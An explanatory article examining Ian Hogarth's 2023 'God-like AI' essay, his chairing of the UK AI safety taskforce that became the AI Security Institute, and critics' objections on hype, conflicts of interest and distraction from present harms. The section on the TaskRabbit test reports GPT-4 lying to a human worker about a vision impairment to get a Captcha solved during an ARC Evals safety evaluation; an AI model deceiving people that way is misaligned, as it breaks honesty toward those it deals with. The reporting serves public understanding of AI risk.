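# Ian Hogarth's "God-like AI" essay and its critics

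## What Hogarth argued in 2023 and the office he was given

In April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth argued that a handful of companies were competing to build machines more capable than any human, that nobody knew how to control such machines, and that governments should slow the companies down. Two months later the British government put him in charge of a new public body for research on AI safety. Critics of the essay, of that body and of the wider alarm about AI have mainly objected that talk of "God-like" machines was hype, that talk of human extinction drew attention from the damage AI was already doing, and that nobody could slow the race anyway. Many of these critics never mentioned Hogarth, and some wrote before his essay came out.

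### The investor and his term

Hogarth first worked on AI as an engineering student at Cambridge, where he built his first robot in 2002 and, three years later, a system that learned to label breast-cancer biopsy images. He later co-founded the music-technology company Songkick. From 2014 he backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, and in 2021 he launched the venture capital fund Plural. He held a small stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He and another investor, Nathan Benaich, wrote the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. He included himself among the people he criticised: "when I say they, I really mean we."

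The essay opens at a dinner in London in February 2023, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. He used the term to mean a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can, though other writers use less demanding definitions. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth went home and thought about his four-year-old son, and his shock gradually turned to anger.

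Hogarth thought the acronym "AGI" understated the importance of the technology, so he called it "God-like AI" instead. He defined this as a "superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He immediately added that no such system existed yet.

The two definitions do not quite match, because a machine that can do any task a human can do is not necessarily superintelligent. Hogarth introduced "God-like AI" as the proper name for AGI, yet later in the essay he wrote that much of the debate is about whether AGI, once it arrives, will be God-like or "merely 'human level'". He connects the weaker idea to the stronger one by predicting, in the closing lines, that somebody will eventually cut humans out of the learning process and so create a system capable of "infinite self-improvement".

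### The argument, premise by premise

Hogarth was writing for a magazine readership and did not number his claims. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI. This is a factual claim.
2. They are getting there far faster than anyone expected, and AGI could arrive soon. The first half is a factual claim about recent years, the second a forecast.
3. Alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is an unsolved problem, and very few people work on it. This is a factual claim.
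4. A God-like AI could slip beyond human control and destroy the human race. This is a forecast.
5. Nobody outside the companies oversees them. This was a factual claim about April 2023.
6. A few private companies should not take decisions that could affect every life on Earth, and the risk of letting them carry on is too high. This is a value judgement.

Therefore governments should take control and slow the race.

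Few people dispute Hogarth's first premise, that AI companies are trying to build systems far more intelligent than humans. DeepMind's founders set out to do this in 2010, and a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a rival five years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe, starts from the same observation in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI sides with Hogarth, but the companies state the aim themselves.

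Hogarth had better evidence for the second premise about the past than about the future. He pointed to the steep growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, and to results such as the American bar exam, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth and its successor GPT-4 in the top tenth. He relied on experts' opinions for arrival dates. He cited his fellow dinner guest and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had told CBS News that his estimate had shortened, conceivably to less than five years. Hogarth acknowledged that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

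Hogarth supported the third premise with figures from the 2021 State of AI report, for which he and Benaich found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the core AGI laboratories. DeepMind had 2% of its staff working on alignment that year and OpenAI about 7%, while Anthropic had 42%. Hogarth put part of the blame on his own trade, venture capital. He had found it hard to persuade other investors to fund alignment because the industry rewarded companies for making systems more capable.

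These figures were already more than a year old when the essay appeared, and they measure effort, not whether that effort was enough. The percentages also fall whenever a company hires salespeople, even if it keeps every alignment researcher it has. Later evidence gives a sense of scale but doesn't update the count. A 2026 job advertisement for the AI Security Institute, the successor to the body Hogarth was to chair, put its staff at about 200, including policy and operations staff as well as researchers. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team. That team assessed whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and did not work on alignment, so the report can't be compared with the old 7%. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)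 gives the broader complaint more support than the specific numbers, with global investment in AI safety still looking small beside the sums spent on building and selling the technology.

To explain why he considered alignment unsolved, Hogarth borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every stated condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The users left out something they cared about, and the system is too powerful for them to correct the omission afterwards. Hogarth added that, unlike engineers who write ordinary software, developers of large AI models "grow" them from data and cannot fully explain why a given input produces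 a given output.

He drew a comparison with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Manhattan Project physicists had asked beforehand whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they understood nuclear physics well enough to show that this was almost impossible. No one could do the equivalent calculation for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The comparison is good, but it doesn't fully support the fourth premise. It shows that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and a reader can accept that while thinking one very unlikely.

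The fourth premise is a claim of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. To support it, Hogarth relied on Russell's scenario and on statements by people building the systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had in 2011 called AI the "number one risk for this century". Altman had said early in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". These are the opinions of well-informed people who also have something to sell, which makes the charge of hype more plausible.

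One could accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, hoped that AGI would help cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and bring "radical abundance", and somebody who shares that hope may think the risk worth taking. Hogarth answered by describing his sister Rosemary, a doctor who had an aggressive brain cancer with no known cure. The family hoped for a new treatment until she died in 2015. He wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in a machine that could solve such problems, but he still judged the risk of going on without proper governance to be too high. Evidence about the pace of AI could not settle this disagreement alone, because the disagreement is also about who may impose a risk on whom.

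He suggested several remedies, from hearings under oath to an international laboratory modelled on Cern. But he expected the race to continue, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments take the danger seriously.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

In late March 2023, a few weeks before Hogarth's essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, set off a debate by publishing an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had recently released, for at least six months. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the scientist Gary Marcus signed it. Hogarth also signed, seeing it as a "valuable first step" towards slowing the race and buying time. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures when he wrote his essay and eventually more than 30,000.

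The letter ran into trouble at once because some of the signatures turned out to be fake and several researchers whose work it cited said they disagreed with it. The three scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI disagreed about the letter. Yoshua Bengio signed it, Yann LeCun mocked it and called people with such worries "doomers", and Geoffrey Hinton's position was somewhere in between. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, issued a statement dismissing existentially dangerous AI as hype. It wanted regulators to address the present harms of AI systems by concentrating on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, made the opposite criticism, that six months was far too short.

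All of these people were responding to the letter. Hogarth reported several of their objections in his essay and replied to some of them, which is one reason later writers treat the letter and the essay as a single target. The letter's first request was for the laboratories to stop voluntarily, whereas Hogarth appealed mainly to governments, because he believed that the people running the laboratories had found no way to slow down together and would welcome being made to. This difference matters for the third objection. No pause followed. Longreads, a website that recommends long articles, selected the essay on 14 April as "insightful — but also terrifying", and by June Hogarth had a government post.

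### The taskforce and its chair

The British government announced the appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on massive datasets. The taskforce had an initial £100 million, and Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave it authority to make decisions quickly. They wanted it to carry out safety research before a global summit Britain would host later that year. AI companies promised it early or priority access to their models.

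The record gives little support for reading the appointment as the government's answer to the essay. The government had committed the £100 million in April, the month the essay appeared. Its announcement in June cited Songkick, Plural and the State of AI report as Hogarth's credentials and did not mention the essay. Sunak later told The New York Times about a Downing Street meeting in 2023 at which Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned him how fast AI was advancing, and the newspaper traces the institute's origin to that meeting. Ministers did not adopt Hogarth's conclusion either. They spoke of growing the economy as well as of safety, and nobody proposed that the taskforce should slow anything down. Hogarth did repeat his third premise in his statement on taking the job, describing AI safety as a field "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

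An investor who advises government on his own industry invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they were meant to restrain. Hogarth therefore agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, records that officials found four investments within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with a stake in a fifth company, Faculty, which he was not required to sell, and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. The sale price was fixed at the June 2023 value so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took office.

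That last condition cost him a great deal. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" and said that, with a mortgage to pay, he had not found it trivial. The sale meant that he did not stand to gain in office from Anthropic's rise, but he still had other ties to the industry. He remained a general partner at Plural, though he took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, and he had written in the essay that he knew many of the leading developers personally.

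The taskforce has changed its name three times. On 7 September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from such systems. In a progress report that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government" and argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The government wanted the name to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, including cyber-attacks,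 chemical and biological weapons, and fraud, according to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. By 2026 the institute had £66 million a year and tested leading models before their release, but it still had no regulatory powers. Hogarth's fifth premise is therefore partly out of date, because a public body now examines the companies' work, but it still largely holds, because AISI cannot make them stop.

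Hogarth was officially chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in mid-2026 and probably still is. The register lists three successive terms for him, the last ending on 9 December 2025, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has not updated it since February 2025, when it recorded his reappointment. He evidently stayed on after December, since the institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. Changes since then have concerned other posts. Henry de Zoete became director in August, as reported in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and on 23 September the government made Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), neither names the chair nor mentions a vacancy.

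## Whether "God-like AI" was an accurate term or hype

People who call "God-like AI" hype can mean different things. Some find the word "God-like" too emotive, some think it describes a machine nobody will ever build, and some suspect that the alarm is good for business. These objections need separate answers, because an emotive word may still be accurate and a claim may be true even if somebody makes money from it.

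### The word

The most direct reply to Hogarth comes from an obscure Substack writer, kai1527427, who went through the essay point by point in *Artificial Intelligence* about a month after it appeared and published the result more than two years later. The writer noticed that Hogarth used "God-like AI" in earnest, not to mock megalomaniac researchers, and concluded that Hogarth wanted an emotional debate.

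kai1527427 predicts that sincere religious believers who hear that companies are about to create a God-like power will drop out of any calm discussion of it. So will people prone to superstition and conspiracy theories, and the two groups together will form a majority for a "massive witch-hunt". The writer cites no survey or example to support this prediction. Hogarth wasn't alone in using the image. In his essay he quoted Timnit Gebru, one of the sharpest critics of the pause letter, telling developers in a talk, "Don't attempt to build a God."

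The Substack reply also warns that such language lets people blame machines for human acts. In Stuart Russell's story about the oceans, somebody has to connect the computer to equipment that can release chemicals, and that person is responsible for what follows. The legal point is sound, but it doesn't refute the story, because holding the operator liable would not restore the oxygen. Hogarth also held people responsible. He blamed the companies and, in part, himself, and he wanted AI leaders to testify under oath.

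kai1527427 made a better complaint, that Hogarth's definition of AGI was far too demanding, and preferred "a universal algorithm capable of performing usefully in a wide variety of environments". By that standard, AGI could arrive without being superhuman at anything. Because Hogarth gave AGI and superintelligence one name, a reader who accepts that AGI in this weaker sense is close may feel bound to accept that superintelligence is close too.

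### The machine

In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, an article in the online magazine Spiked, the Telegraph columnist Andrew Orlowski (2023) mocked the British and American governments for fearing "a technology that doesn't exist and may never exist". He used the phrase "god-like artificial intelligence" but did not name Hogarth. His targets were Westminster in general, Rishi Sunak and Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford.

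Hogarth had already conceded that the technology did not exist, so the disagreement is about whether it "may never" exist. Orlowski pointed out that chatbots invent facts, and cited Stanford research in which GPT-4 was wrong in 59% of clinical situations and gave potentially lethal advice in 7%. Those are serious failings in a 2023 product, but they are weak evidence about its successors. He also argued that about $500 million from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had bought respectability for a fringe idea. As evidence of the change, he noted that the government's 2021 AI strategy had given existential risk three paragraphs in 62 pages. The money may have contributed to that change, but the release of ChatGPT after the strategy was published surely did.

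Yann LeCun called supporters of the pause letter "doomers" before Hogarth's essay came out. The nickname contains no claim that a reader could check.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, offered a more substantial reason for doubt when he and Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Lawrence disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred "human analogue machine". He was drawing a comparison with the MONIAC, a machine that models the British economy with tanks of water, because money flows rather as water does. Its operator changes a tax rate and watches the tanks fill. Lawrence said that a language model imitates human thought in a similar way. Its developers compress an enormous amount of human writing into a computer, and the result reconstructs human conversation,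 including its mistakes. He added that no form of universal intelligence could ever dominate, and that the human form is just the one we happen to use.

If Lawrence is right, "God-like" rests on a confusion, because there is no single scale of intelligence with a god at the top. But to be dangerous, a machine would only need to outdo people at the particular things that keep them in control, such as writing software or planning. Lawrence told the peers that a computer takes in information at many millions of times the human rate, and a copy of human thinking that works at that speed is not obviously harmless. Hogarth was invited to add to Lawrence's answer and called it "a bit of a trap" to think language models are useful only for language, since researchers had already used them to operate software tools and model proteins.

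Lawrence was describing language models to the committee, not reviewing the essay. He still thought the technology mattered. He compared the moment to the invention of writing, and worried most about the power of the people who control the machines.

### The beneficiaries

Hogarth himself reported in his essay that Gebru's institute had called existentially dangerous God-like AI "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital. He was loosely paraphrasing a statement that Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published on 31 March, two weeks before the essay, in response to the pause letter. They did not use the phrase "God-like AI" or say that companies were using hype to raise money.

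They did argue that hype and alarmism steer discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wrote that inflating what automated systems can do misleads people into seeing a sentient being behind the text and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They also described the race towards ever larger AI experiments as a series of choices driven by profit. One of the four authors, Margaret Mitchell, came closer to alleging self-interest in a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, saying that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. In *FrankenTech*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) asked whether the technology leaders behind the letter were sincere or "merely jockeying for position", given that Elon Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI. Neither Mitchell nor Skidelsky was writing about Hogarth.

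Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* comes nearer to him. It presents an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, which looked into the taskforce's members shortly before the Bletchley Park summit and described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest". The findings concern four people:

- Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.
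- Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google in grants since 2016.
- David Krueger, a researcher, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders.
- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

The Citizens reported nothing against Hogarth. They mentioned him only when quoting a government press release, which made him and the department responsible for dealing with any conflict between his business interests and his public duties, and then asked whether the same rule covered everyone else. They showed that several people around him had ties to AI companies, or to funders who already worried about extinction, but not that those ties altered any decision. They did not address why Hogarth chose the term "God-like AI". The Anthropic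 shares he disclosed in the essay and later sold are a stronger reason to suspect him of promoting his own investments, but his incentive is still unclear, because he was asking governments to restrain a company he partly owned.

Even if all these people did stand to gain, that would be a good reason not to take their word for the claim, but it would not make the claim false. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he ridiculed the letter, and Lawrence holds a professorship named after DeepMind. Ignoring everyone with an interest would leave few people on either side who understand the technology. Readers can check Hogarth's evidence without judging anyone's sincerity.

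### The bar exam

Hogarth took his claim that GPT-4 jumped from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of bar exam candidates from OpenAI. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 a score of 213, and puts these at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. OpenAI did not explain how it converted the scores to percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a figure near the 90th percentile comes from charts for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so a given score ranks higher among them. Other comparisons give GPT-4 a lower percentile.

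| Compared with | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | about 10th | about 90th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly, but doubted its essay marks because the graders had used neither the official rubric nor trained bar examiners. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower estimate, according to a Reuters report in VnExpress, *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez makes the stronger case on the percentile, since comparing GPT-4 with February candidates is hard to defend. But even the revised figures show a large improvement, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd among first-time candidates.

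Hogarth offered GPT-4's bar exam result as an example of capabilities that "jump sharply" when developers add ten times more compute or data. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much more of either GPT-4 received, and comparing two models is not enough to tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. GPT-4's gain of 80 percentile points on the bar exam was also by far the largest on any test OpenAI reported. It gained 40 points on the law-school admission test and none on a graduate writing test.

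Percentiles exaggerate progress through the middle of the field, where candidates' scores are close together. By Martínez's estimates, a first-time candidate who gains 30 points moves from the 31st percentile to the 64th if they start at 270, but only from the 93rd to the 99th if they start at 340.

### Sudden jumps

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. That year, Wei and colleagues defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main objection, raised by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tests.

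A model's test score can rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves evenly. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when all five digits are right, raising the model's chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% to 90% raises its chance of earning credit from about 3% to 17% to 59%.

That doesn't explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, on which models improved abruptly even when researchers gave partial credit.

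In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden gains in ability inside small language models. They trained models of five sizes, ten times each from different random starting points. They counted a skill as learned once the model's most likely next word or symbol was correct. They also tracked the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can show gradual improvement. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, this probability stayed close to zero for much of training, then leapt between one saved version of the model and the next. The leap came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the last version saved before the leap, most of the ability appeared early.

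Some skills arrive abruptly, at least in small models on simple tasks. But Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varied randomly between training runs, though larger models acquired the skills sooner on average. Hogarth had described a more regular pattern, in which a system behaves very differently each time its developers multiply its resources by ten.

The point about scoring is less reassuring for safety than it seems, because many dangerous acts, such as trying to break into a computer, either work or fail. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can still surprise people unless somebody measures that skill and projects it forward.

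### The TaskRabbit worker

Hogarth also described a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker, Hogarth wrote, "helped the AI override the test".

ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives a less dramatic account in *The TaskRabbit example*. Its researchers told the model that it could not solve Captchas and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a Captcha-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the web browser for the model. When the model got stuck and proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve Captchas.

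However, no tester had told the model to lie. It wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then it did so. The worker supplied the answers, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to the website, and the researcher ended the test.

Hogarth was right that GPT-4 could deceive a person to finish a job. But he left out that the model had human help and failed at the end, both of which matter to a claim about autonomy. The testers had also chosen the goal, so the episode is not evidence of a machine seeking power on its own initiative.

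### "Underhyped"

At the Lords hearing, Lord Hall asked the witnesses what was hype and what was reality over the next three years. Hogarth said that if he had to choose, he "would pick underhyped", because exponential growth always takes people by surprise. He said developers had increased the compute available to a model by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might increase it by up to another factor of a million in the next. He expected money to drive the growth, since investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in ten years.

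These factors are easier to judge as doubling times. A 100-million-fold rise in 120 months is about 26.6 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. A millionfold rise over the same period is about 20 doublings, or one every six months. Hogarth was therefore forecasting slower, though still extremely fast, growth.

Hogarth's essay included a graph from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which measured the growth in training compute across more than 100 notable AI systems. The paper's growth rates are lower than the one Hogarth gave for the past decade.

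| Rate | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, past decade | 4.5 months | 100 million |
| Hogarth, upper forecast for next decade | 6 months | 1 million |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 2 million |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 4,500 |

Part of the gap comes from Hogarth's starting point. He put the largest model of 2012 at 10¹⁶ operations, while the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all models from 2012 onwards starts at about 10¹⁷. Starting from their figure cuts the rise to ten-million-fold and lengthens the doubling time to just over five months. The slower rate for the largest models is based on only 16 systems, and the researchers warned that it might be noise. Earlier estimates ranged from a doubling every 3.4 months to one every two years or more, depending on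 the systems and years included.

Their data stop in 2022, so they test Hogarth's account of the past but not his forecast. That forecast implies that by December 2026 the largest models should be using up to about 90 times the compute of those in September 2023. It was far more cautious than the forecast in his essay, where he had expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest in 2023. If compute doubles every six months, a hundredfold rise takes more than three years.

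Compute is an input, and a million times more of it does not make a model a million times better. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a model's basic prediction error falls along a smooth power law, so each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute cut the error by 10%, a million times would cut it by a little under half. That might still transform what a model could do, as the five-digit sum suggests, but the compute figures alone cannot show that it would.

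### What AI could do by late 2026

The three years Lord Hall asked about ended in September 2026, and Hogarth chose correctly on capability. At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that real-world adoption was in its infancy and that no one had "figured out the killer use case". More than a billion people now use AI. Models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hogarth's table of AI abilities in 2022 listed models as writing 40% of a software engineer's code. They now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

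This record weakens some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. Orlowski relied on the mistakes of 2023's chatbots, which were a poor guide to what followed. Lawrence's analogy still describes how language models learn, but it now implies much less about their limits, because nobody had written the missing proof for a machine to reconstruct. The record does not affect the objection that Hogarth's name for AGI assumes too much, because that objection never depended on AI being weak.

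None of these achievements amounts to a God-like system as Hogarth defined it, because his definition also included autonomy and the power to transform the world. A great proof is evidence of extraordinary mathematical ability, but provides almost no evidence of autonomy or that power. AI's growing role in AI research is more relevant, because Hogarth predicted that somebody would eventually remove humans from the learning process. People still decide which models to train, pay for the data centres and choose what to release. A system that designed and trained its own successors without this human involvement would be much stronger evidence for his term than another solved problem.

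## Whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms

Hogarth could be right about where AI is heading and still have done damage by saying so. Some critics think that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and exploitative labour practices. Put in order, their argument is:

1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
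2. Extinction scenarios take a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. That is a bad trade, because the present harms are certain and extinction is speculative.

Ministers have limited time, but an hour spent on extinction need not be taken from work on bias. It may be taken from promoting AI or from something unrelated, and alarm about one danger of AI may make people look harder at the others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks a similar version of the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. For instance, investment in AI rose alongside talk of extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

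### The critics and their targets

On 6 June, twelve days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment, Lawrence (2023) wrote to the technology secretary, Chloe Smith. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who later appeared beside Hogarth in the Lords, was then interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a member of the AI Council, both of which advised the government. He was concerned at the turn "the wider public debate" had taken and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats", but mentioned neither Hogarth nor the taskforce. As an alternative, he listed measures already under way, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on competition in digital markets and a transparency standard for algorithms. The day after he wrote, the Prime Minister announced a global summit on AI safety.

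The journal Nature made the same complaint that month in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as part of the wider debate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, addressed the taskforce in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published on 18 July 2023. None of the report's 18 recommendations was to stop worrying about extreme risks. The institute wanted ministers to define "safety" broadly and to fund groups representing vulnerable people to take part in the taskforce's work and the summit. It expected the solutions to known harms and to "putative 'existential' risks" to depend on the same institutional capabilities. For example, a regulator that can make a developer hand over its test results can check them for racial bias or for signs that a system could help someone make a pathogen.

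Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, told the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that Britain had no regulator for recruitment or employment, and that nobody directly regulated some of central government's own work, such as running the benefits and tax systems. Regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines received tens of millions of pounds a year, and he thought AI needed spending on that scale. He was complaining about neglect, but he did not blame it on fear of extinction.

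City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* borrows Hogarth's adjective but names neither him nor the taskforce. It argues that the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit used talk of life and death to get people to take part, and overlooked jobs. But it also describes "a great swell of action" in response, with fringe events across the country, union motions on ChatGPT and ministers approaching research organisations. If that account is right, the talk of extinction brought more attention to AI in the workplace.

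James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. He argued that predictions of "machine godhood" serve the companies that make them, while Amazon warehouse workers live under algorithmic surveillance and content moderators suffer trauma for low pay. He did not name Hogarth, but he wrote that the taskforce's mandate "centers on extreme, hypothetical risks". He gave better evidence of the present harms than of concern about extinction distracting from them. Britain is the best case among the three governments he cited, because he conceded that the United States had covered civil rights, labour and discrimination in its executive order on AI, and that the European Union's AI Act does attempt to regulate present harms.

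### Hogarth's reply

Hogarth had anticipated the objection in his essay, which described two paths to disaster. One "harms specific groups of people and is already doing ...", while the other could rapidly affect all life on Earth. His examples of the first were a Belgian man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, users of the companion app Replika who felt bereaved when its makers changed it, and the use of cloned voices and faces for fraud. He thought that present and future harms overlapped and that people should tackle both "concurrently and urgently". He thought this should be possible given the billions that companies were spending on AI.

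The objection about political time is stronger than the one about money, because the companies have billions to fund research on both extinction and present harms, while ministers have limited time for either. Hogarth also gave present harms little space and aimed his main proposals at AGI. He did suggest regulating narrower AI systems the way governments regulate new drugs, with trials before release, which would have been a demanding rule for the systems that worried Lawrence.

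Hogarth looked for common ground with Timnit Gebru, who advised against building a God and offered a practical alternative: "Build well-scoped, well-defined systems instead." He wrote that many alignment researchers had been arguing the same thing. Gebru and these researchers agree about what engineers should build, but they compete for attention because they disagree about what officials should do while companies ignore that advice.

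*Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, a Financial Times column carried by Today in the Markets, praises Hogarth's proposals and says policymakers should take both extinction risk and present harms seriously. It quotes the Oxford ethicist John Tasioulas, who suggested that the two camps were mostly arguing about different things. People in AI safety tend to see the technology as the source of the problem and look for a technical solution, while people in AI ethics look at the society and economy around it. The dispute is therefore partly about whose expertise governments hire, which matters for judging the taskforce.

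### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

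Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

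The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p |
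|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

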